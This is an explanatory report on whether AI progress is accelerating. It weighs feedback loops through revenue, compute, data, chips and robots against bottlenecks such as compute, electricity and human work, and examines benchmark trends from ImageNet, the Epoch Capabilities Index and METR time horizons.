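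They have not yet estimated this version, but the figures above are enough for a rough estimate. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, ECI rises by 6.5 × ln 12, or about 16 points. If better models caused all of the threefold growth in revenue, each point raised revenue by ln 3 / 16, or about 7%. The estimate follows the model in assuming that new compute rises in proportion to revenue and that two thirds of research spending goes on compute. The cautious column assumes that AI only doubles researchers' productivity and that better models caused half the growth in revenue. Both columns leave out data because nobody has measured its effect.

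| Channel | Generous | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps with research | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Revenue buys training compute | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Revenue buys research compute | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.31 | 0.65 |

Each of the three channels is too weak to pass the threshold alone. Together they pass it in the generous case but fall well short in the cautious one, and the available figures are too rough to rule out either. The generous case is probably too high, because companies also gain customers as people learn to use existing models, which would raise revenue even if capability did not improve.

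A more basic problem is that AI companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. This can make the loop faster, since a promising model may attract money long before it earns any. But if investors have already paid for an expected improvement, the new model will bring in more money only if it is better than they expected. A good model that falls short of their expectations could even reduce funding. Measuring this loop would require knowing how the cost of raising money changes when capabilities improve, and there are no credible estimates of that.

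One company's growth can also overstate growth for the whole industry. A company with rising revenue can buy chips that a competitor would otherwise have bought. If every company tries to do the same, chip prices rise until manufacturers produce more.

Cheaper AI may or may not lead to more spending on compute. Epoch AI considered this question after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with unusually little compute. Spending as a share of the economy rises if AI easily replaces other things people buy, such as human labour, and falls if it does not. So far it has risen. Investment in AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms became far more efficient.

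Spending on ordinary computing hardware also grew at first, from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, but it has since fallen to about 0.6%, even though computers have kept getting cheaper. One explanation is that most people had all the devices they could use. Demand for AI might reach the same limit once everyone has a good chatbot. It could keep growing if AI does work that companies now pay people for, since labour receives about 60% of US GDP, a hundred times as much as computing hardware.

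### Data from use

People who use AI can help improve it by producing training data. When programmers accept, correct or reject an agent's work, they create examples that pair a realistic task with a judgement of the result. A better agent attracts more users, who supply more of these examples. The delay between collecting the data and improving the agent can be short, because a developer can fine-tune an existing model on new data without repeating its pre-training.

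The strength of this loop is unknown for language models. Cunningham and colleagues include it in their equations, but they found hardly any estimates even of how much companies spend on data. The best measurements come from the robot fleet experiments, where the number of attempts per failure rose roughly in line with the number of robots. But in those experiments, paid operators scored every attempt on a few chosen tasks, whereas ordinary customers mostly repeat similar requests, and many never say whether the answer was right.

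### The slower loops through chips and robots

The eigenvalue condition determines whether progress accelerates, but the time each loop takes determines how soon anyone would notice. If one pass through a loop improves AI by 10% and takes three months, AI becomes 3.1 times as good in three years, whereas if the same pass takes three years, AI improves by only 10% in that time.

Forethought compares the three loops behind its rough probabilities, assuming that AI does all the relevant work and faces no obstacles such as regulation.

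| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip designs | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

The feedback loops most likely to accelerate, chip design and chip production, are also the slowest. For chip design, Forethought relies on historical data in which each doubling of hardware research led to about five doublings of computation per dollar. It expects a lower return from cognitive work alone, because chip research also needs physical experiments. For chip production, the argument is that if robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots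 raises output further.

The delays also affect the order of events. AI companies can automate their own software research first, using data they already have. Chip engineers pass on much of their knowledge from person to person, so AI has less data to learn from. Automating the construction of chip factories would probably come last because it involves the widest range of physical work. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software progress surges and then slows after about a thousandfold gain, and slower growth through chips and factories follows later.

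Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) looks more closely at robots that build robots. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Forethought estimates that it could double in about a year with today's robot hardware if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note.

Part of that estimate comes from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced goods worth about half its physical capital. If factories made only more factories and machines, the stock of both would double in about two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this. It also considers a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. It then lengthens that time because the robots would need new factories, which would be extremely expensive to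 build in weeks.

Robots would multiply at a constant rate unless they also became easier to make. Based on learning curves in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, the first three would last a year each, the next three would last six months each, and the last three would last three months each. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years. Unitree's robot dogs improved more slowly, at a rate that would take more than seven doublings to halve their price. If the growth rate took seven doublings to double, the same 512-fold growth would take eight years.

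These robots could build power plants and chip factories, and so increase the supply of compute. But no robots today can run such a factory or reproduce themselves without people. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours suggests that the feedback loops beyond algorithms may take five to 20 years rather than a few months, but considers the case for acceleration stronger than most people realise.

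### Models that run several loops together

Davidson and colleagues combine technological and economic feedback loops in one model, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth became infinite within six years when AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Real growth cannot become infinite, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until it reaches a limit outside the model.

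The result requires strikingly little automation in other sectors. It is consistent with the estimate that feedback is currently too weak, because the simulation starts from full automation of software research, which no company has reached. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The outcome therefore depends largely on the assumed speed of automation, and the trends used for calibration come from years when people did most of the research.

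*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which covers the wider economy. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

In the default scenario, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode in which economists assess the model. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* says over a fifth of the world's yearly output could go back into AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project.

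The model produces such investment largely because a single planner chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner also knows in advance how much compute automation will require. Real investors do not know this, compete with one another and cannot keep all the benefits of their research. An optional part of the model adds uncertainty, which can reduce or delay investment.

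The speed of growth depends heavily on how much compute full automation needs, how costly it is to expand chip production quickly, and how well automated tasks can substitute for tasks that still need people. *GATE* lists omissions that may make its modeled growth too fast, such as data, which are especially expensive to collect for physical work, and others that may make it too slow, such as AI speeding up research outside AI. The gap between $25 trillion and actual spending is better evidence of how far the model's planner differs from real investors than of what will happen in 2027.

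### Narrow and broad acceleration

The research loop needs only the skills that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. AI could therefore speed up its own research while remaining mediocre at other work, such as running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if they keep responding to better algorithms. Suppose a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency now makes AI 5% better at general office work. If data on that work run short, the next 10% gain might make AI only 1% better. Algorithms could then advance faster every year while AI's performance at office work improved more slowly.

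Company results show little sign of broad acceleration so far. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

A purely narrow acceleration would bring in less money for chips, because customers pay for AI that helps with their own work. AI companies would then have to rely on investors who expected broader abilities to follow. Some narrow improvements also soon reach a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, optimisation can at most double its speed.

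Narrow progress could still spread to other kinds of work. An AI that is good only at improving algorithms might find a method that lets models learn unfamiliar jobs from a few examples, which would make them useful where data are scarce.

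## Bottlenecks in compute, power and human work

The case against the four-input claim is that some inputs will stay scarce and hard to replace. If so, growth will increasingly depend on whichever grows most slowly, as it did on data in the compute-and-data formula, and rapid gains in the others will help less and less.

### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones calls the slow steps of a process its weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals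 whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose an AI research team needs 100 days to test a new training method: 80 days for planning, writing code and analysing results, and 20 days waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the team's own work 100 times as fast, that work takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 20.8 days, an overall speedup of 4.8 times. Making the team's work another ten times as fast would raise the overall speedup only to 4.98 times. Doubling the speed of the experiments instead would raise it to 9.3 times.

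Automation here raises research output nearly fivefold, and further growth then depends on how quickly experiments get faster. If AI took four years to speed up the team's work this much, output would grow by an average of 48% a year and then almost stop growing. Someone measuring output in the third year could easily mistake a temporary boost for lasting acceleration.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for the gain when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks:

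gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here s is those tasks' share of total cost, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which must be below one. With s = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives the research team's maximum gain of five.

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 for the US economy. At that value, if machines took over half of all paid work, worth about a third of GDP, and did it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only about 18%. Infinitely productive software would add no more than about 2%, even with σ = 0.5, because software is about 2% of GDP. These calculations hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so GDP would rise further if the replaced workers moved into the remaining jobs.

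The limit depends heavily on σ. The table applies the formula to AI research where half the cost is work that AI could do in unlimited amounts and half is compute for experiments.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.89 | about 300× |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case with an elasticity of 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Ten years of progress would then take four months. A bottleneck can therefore cap the speed of progress and still allow a large acceleration.

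### How long weak links last

The formula assumes a fixed set of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across US business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030. It then explodes around 2060 if machines can eventually do every task.

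If people always have to do 5% of the tasks, infinitely productive machines in the other 95% would raise output only about 3.6-fold. After that, the economy would grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining work.

The dates are very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's answers to estimate how quickly tasks had been automated, and they call this measurement "heroic". At the estimated rate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across US business. If automation was only half as fast, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

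Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that their model spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to direct it at the bottlenecks. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that specifically speeds up its own development. Coey suggests adding digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour.

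History partly supports both sides. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the US would have lost 87% of its business productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if machines had never spread beyond the tasks they did in 1950. Most of that growth therefore depended on people continuing to remove bottlenecks. But over the past 150 years, average income has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer.

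AI research may follow a different path from a whole economy because it involves fewer kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better AI as both increasing the research each chip does and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Only the second effect removes the human bottleneck. If the 20 slow days in the research project were for human judgement instead of experiments, and AI cut them to ten, the largest possible speed-up would rise from five times to ten times. Cutting them to one day would raise it to 100 times. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could hold back research even after AI can do all the human work.

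### Whether researchers can replace experiments

More researchers might make up for scarce compute by designing experiments more carefully and running only the most promising ones. But they would still have to test their ideas, and some tests need a lot of compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

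The method uses the large fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should respond by using much more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage rise in compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute was 2.58. It implies that if wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, companies would use about 380 times as much compute per researcher. At that elasticity, labour could easily replace compute, so a shortage of chips would not stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

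For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of raw compute. They divided a company's research compute by the compute it used for training. Each arithmetic operation had become cheaper, but the leading models had grown so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

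Under the first estimate, the software feedback loop could accelerate progress on a fixed stock of chips if returns to research were high enough. Under the second, it could do so only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could produce explosive progress, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Assuming a fixed ratio would distort both estimates if the true ratio changed over time, though not if it stayed constant. The second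 estimate is especially fragile because, with a fixed ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data.

The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu inferred many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below one means compute would eventually become a bottleneck. Even so, according to the table above, research could speed up by a factor in the hundreds at most if labour made up half its cost.

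In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms can't relieve the shortage. They let a company do more with the same chips, but they also raise the standard that a near-frontier experiment has to match. This assumption seems too strict for questions that researchers can settle with a small model, but reasonable for innovations that work only at scale.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the whole debate rests on shaky data and assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

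### Slower compute growth and the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what would happen if compute grew more slowly. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Y is METR's 50% time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. The parameter λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency soon grows at λ/β times that rate. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

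Both compute and the time horizon grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that a 1% rise in effective compute, A × C, always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total compute, then

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute.

The time horizon doubled about every seven months over those years. If the exponential growth rate of compute halved, the horizon would double every 14 months. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which would then take 8.6 years instead of 4.3, a delay of 4.3 years. Reaching a 40-hour week takes only 5.3 doublings, so the same slowdown would delay it by 3.1 years.

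Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that the 50% horizon will reach one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. The delay for the 80% horizon is seven years, because that horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

The largest assumption is that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. This rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing research on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the result, as halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of human ones, and if they could replace experiments, the projected delays would be too long.

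Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the time horizons well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains levelled off slightly at the top. If those diminishing returns are real, the 50% horizon would reach one week seven years late instead of two years late. The link between slower compute growth and slower progress is more credible than these dates, because the test covered only two model families and many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

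### Electricity and construction

The consultancy Bain (2025) estimates that computing could need 200 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2030, half of it in the United States, where electricity demand has been fairly flat for 20 years. New power plants and transmission lines can take four years or longer. Bain also expects shortages of construction services, chips, cooling systems and electrical switchgear, but says electricity supply may be the hardest to expand.

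Long construction times do the most harm when demand grows faster than planned. Suppose a power company expects data centres to need 20% more electricity each year, but demand rises by 50%. After four years, supply has doubled while demand has grown fivefold, so data centres get only about two fifths of the power they want. If the company then plans for 50% growth, supply starts growing at that rate four years later. The shortage slows growth for several years and leaves data-centre capacity below its earlier trend, but it need not slow growth permanently.

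A shortage of memory chips could cause a similar delay, because processors sit idle while they wait for data. Memory does not seem to have been the main limit recently, since Epoch AI's index of capacity for running agents, which includes memory, has grown faster than arithmetic capacity. A later shortage could still slow growth until manufacturers built more factories.

Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is about one month of worldwide AI capital spending, which is now nearly $1 trillion a year. Developers can build some of the cancelled projects elsewhere. So far opposition has mostly reduced the level of capacity in particular places. It would slow overall growth only if the share of projects it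 blocked kept rising.

### Paying for more compute

Higher prices for scarce inputs should attract investment, and the past year's spending supports this. In 2025 Bain estimated that meeting demand for computing would take about $500 billion of capital a year, and that data centre owners would need about $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain it. Bain expected revenue to fall $800 billion short, even if companies moved all their own computing to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI. Annual capital spending has since reached nearly twice the $500 billion Bain estimated.

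Investors supplied that money before the revenue existed. By Bain's ratio, spending of $1 trillion a year needs about $4 trillion of revenue. If revenue falls far short, investment could drop sharply, which would slow the growth of compute until demand caught up.

Spending on compute seems to have grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2022. If it kept growing that fast from $1 trillion, it would exceed the output of the world economy in about six years. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, spending growth will have to slow well before then, even if the investments succeed. After that, compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, which is much slower than its recent growth. This limit has no obvious end date.

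### Pauses and slow adoption

A developer can also pause training deliberately, for example to improve its security. A one-month pause delays that developer's later models by about a month, or less if its researchers keep finding better algorithms. Growth can then resume at the old rate. A rule that capped yearly growth in training compute would slow progress as long as it was in force. Cunningham and colleagues think political barriers have become more likely since the Trump administration, which had favoured little regulation, reacted to Claude Mythos.

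Slow adoption by firms mainly delays the revenue that pays for AI's inputs. In the survey where nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI so far, they expected it to raise their firms' output by only 0.8% over the next three years. If every firm adopted a useful system three years late, the benefits would arrive three years later but eventually be just as large. The delay matters more if investors lose patience in the meantime. Revenue also understates how useful AI already is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than AI companies earn from them.

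### Replacing one input with another

Developers can get better answers from an existing model by running it more, instead of training a larger one. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use for AI research imply that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth 16% to 35% more AI workers. Ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. A developer who could not do the larger training run would need roughly 9 to 90 times as much inference to do the same amount of research. The underlying experiments are old, and this ratio may have improved since.

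At the lower end, inference could replace training for many purposes. At the upper end, this would make sense only for valuable problems that need solving only once, such as finding a better algorithm. A developer can spread inference over many small data centres, which avoids the need for one very large power supply, but it still needs chips and electricity.

Reinforcement learning can also make up for scarce human text, though mainly in subjects where a computer can check the answers. But it uses more compute and needs new training environments, so these partly replace text as the bottleneck.

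### Small experiments in place of large ones

If researchers could learn from an experiment a thousandth the size of the leading model, they could run 1,000 times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second version. A constant thousandfold saving raises the rate of discovery at any given time but does not remove the bottleneck, because experiments still have to grow with the leading models. To escape it, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

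Small experiments cannot show the value of every innovation. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it mostly on small models in 2019, when memory was rarely a problem, so they saw little benefit. It became important as models grew. Someone who understood the memory problem might have predicted this, but the small experiments alone would not have shown it.

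The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer can do with limited compute. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But this comparison leaves out the experiments before the final run. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that experiments take most of the research and development compute at Chinese companies too, so a small final run does not mean the research behind it used little compute.

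## Whether measured progress has accelerated

Measurements of past progress are needed to tell whether feedback between the inputs has sped up AI progress more than bottlenecks have slowed it. If the inputs reinforce each other strongly, overall progress should have sped up by more than faster growth in the inputs can explain.

### Image recognition and self-driving cars

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from about 1.2 million labelled examples. An answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among the program's five guesses. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, a design from the 1980s that applies the same small filters across an image. They trained it for about six days on two graphics cards made for video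 games. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The dataset, the chips and the basic design all existed before 2012. The winners of 2010 and 2011 had the dataset, but they used older methods that gained little from it. Convolutional networks read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, when a network with 60 million parameters would have been far too slow to train. Combining the three therefore probably produced a much larger gain than using them separately, but Krizhevsky's team also used newer techniques, so the contest didn't isolate the effect of the combination.

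The best error rate then fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. Relative to the previous year, it fell by 9% in 2011, 41% in 2012, 24% in 2013, 43% in 2014 and 46% in 2015. The combination brought a jump, then several years of faster progress while other teams copied the approach and built deeper networks.

Self-driving cars went differently. Sensors, chips and neural networks all improved quickly in the 2010s, and several companies promised driverless cars by about 2020. In 2020, Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, but the service stayed small for some time. Developers still needed more experience with rare, dangerous situations and more proof that their cars could handle them.

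*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years, however fast their computers were. For most of the 2010s, progress was rapid when measured by image-recognition accuracy but almost absent when measured by driverless trips. Trips increased later, and by spring 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

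### Long-run records of technology

Two memorable cases cannot show what usually happens. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and computer hardware. They fitted six formulas to each technology's early data to predict the later data. Wright's law, the formula behind the learning curves for Unitree's robots, was the most accurate. A generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate.

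The two laws were hard to tell apart because production also tended to grow exponentially. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and cumulative output grows by 50% a year. Costs then fall by about 12% every year, so a forecaster who ignores production and extends the yearly trend will make the same prediction as one who uses production. Errors in the predictions by Nagy and colleagues grew at an increasing rate as the forecasts reached further ahead, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 for each additional year.

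Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a constant trend plus a random shock. In the simplest version,

variance of forecast error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m),

where σ is the typical size of the yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past years used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With σ = 0.15 and m = 5, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.2 after one year, 1.6 after five and 2.3 after ten. A version that lets shocks carry over between years matched the actual errors well across 53 technologies.

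A technology can therefore stay ahead of its old trend for years after a few lucky shocks, even if its underlying rate of improvement has not changed. A real change in the rate can also be hard to detect. Suppose a technology with σ = 0.15 goes from improving by 10% a year to improving by 20%. With two years of data on each side of the change, the standard error of the difference is 15 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a 10-point increase.

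Both studies tracked costs rather than capabilities, and Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement. The results describe how successful technologies get cheaper and may not apply to a technology held back by a missing input.

### Why joint improvements usually look steady

Most of these technologies combined many improving parts, and many of those parts must have reinforced each other, as when a better solar cell makes a better factory more valuable. Yet costs mostly fell at steady percentage rates. When inputs multiply, as compute and algorithmic efficiency did in the earlier example, their product follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart if each grows at a steady percentage rate.

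Jumps in individual components also average out. If a product depends on a single component that improves tenfold once a decade, the product improves in sudden jumps. If it depends on ten components, and each improves by 26% once a decade in a different year, the product improves by 26% every year and still gets about ten times better over the decade. A breakthrough like the one in 2012 is obvious in a contest on a single task but might barely show in a broad index.

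Diminishing returns are another reason, because engineers tend to find the easy improvements first. This offsets some of the extra value that each improvement gains from the others, though the two effects need not cancel. The long-run records suggest only that improvements have rarely reinforced one another strongly enough to keep raising the growth rate for decades.

The growth rate of a total can also rise when the growth rates of its parts do not. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth rose as Anthropic's share of revenue increased. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and the other starts with 10%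 and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

### The faster trend since 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The faster rate has lasted, with Epoch AI finding a steady rise of 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

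The newest score is above that line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. That is 20 points above the record a year earlier, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. One model is too little evidence of a new trend, and old scores can move by a few points because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as it adds models.

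Ho and colleagues tested whether the change in 2024 was real by fitting two connected straight lines to the best scores, changing slope where the fit was best. On their original scale, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95-fold, just below the twofold increase they required to call it an acceleration. In simulated records without an acceleration, the test still detected one 38% of the time on average, and 54% of the time in the worst conditions. A positive result would therefore raise a 50% prior probability of an acceleration to at most about 72%. Ho and colleagues add that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single change of slope.

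Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It fits eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper judges each curve by how well it predicts the results of models released up to six months later.

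On the first three measures, a single straight line from 2023 onward predicted worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

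The three measures that agree mostly follow the same leading models, so they are not independent. They also lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

### METR's doubling times

The growth rate of the time horizon depends on where the trend starts and which tasks METR uses. For 2019 to 2025, METR reported a doubling time of seven months. It then revised its tasks, which shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). Globaia gives 129 days for the trend since 2023 on the revised tasks.

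| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original | 7 months | 3.3× |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 129 days | 7.1× |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10× |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17× |

The later the trend starts, the faster the growth, as one would expect if progress had sped up. But growth since 2024 looks steep partly because it is measured from the end of a flat period. At 129 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about 8.5 times in the three years from the start of 2023. At 89 days, it doubles about 8.2 times in the two years from the start of 2024. Fitted trends do not add up exactly, but these two imply that the horizon hardly grew in 2023, when GPT-4 led for most of the year.

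Changing the tasks also had a large effect. Time horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. As a result, measured growth since 2024 was 22% faster for the same models. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, so changing the tasks had about half as large an effect as the acceleration itself.

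METR's tasks are also becoming too short to measure the most capable models. By April 2026 the longest time horizon was about 17 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The time-horizon data are therefore evidence that growth sped up in 2024, but they cannot show whether it sped up again in 2026.

Progress looks slower on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that from June to October 2026, the time horizon of OpenAI's models on the company's own work, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, and he used little or no data from Anthropic. But he is probably right that tasks with clear pass-or-fail results make progress look faster than it is on messier work.

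### What could explain the change in 2024

The main explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New input: reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | A jump and a faster trend, mainly for reasoning models and on checkable tasks | Mostly fits |
| More spending | A matching rise in the growth of compute | Does not fit total compute |
| Interaction between inputs | Growth that keeps speeding up as the inputs grow | Not clearly visible |
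| Benchmark choice | Little change on tests that developers did not target | Partly fits |

The spending explanation is the easiest to check. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon's exponential growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Shortening the horizon's doubling time from seven months to four would therefore require compute's exponential growth rate to be 1.75 times as high, so compute would have to grow about 17-fold a year instead of fivefold. Compute growth did not rise anywhere near that much. OpenAI's research and training compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025, and worldwide growth in new chip capacity slowed after 2023.

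Part of the faster trend could still come from spending more on running the models, an effect that these totals miss. Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, and the ECI doesn't account for price or speed. Researchers could check for this effect by comparing old and new models with the same budget per question.

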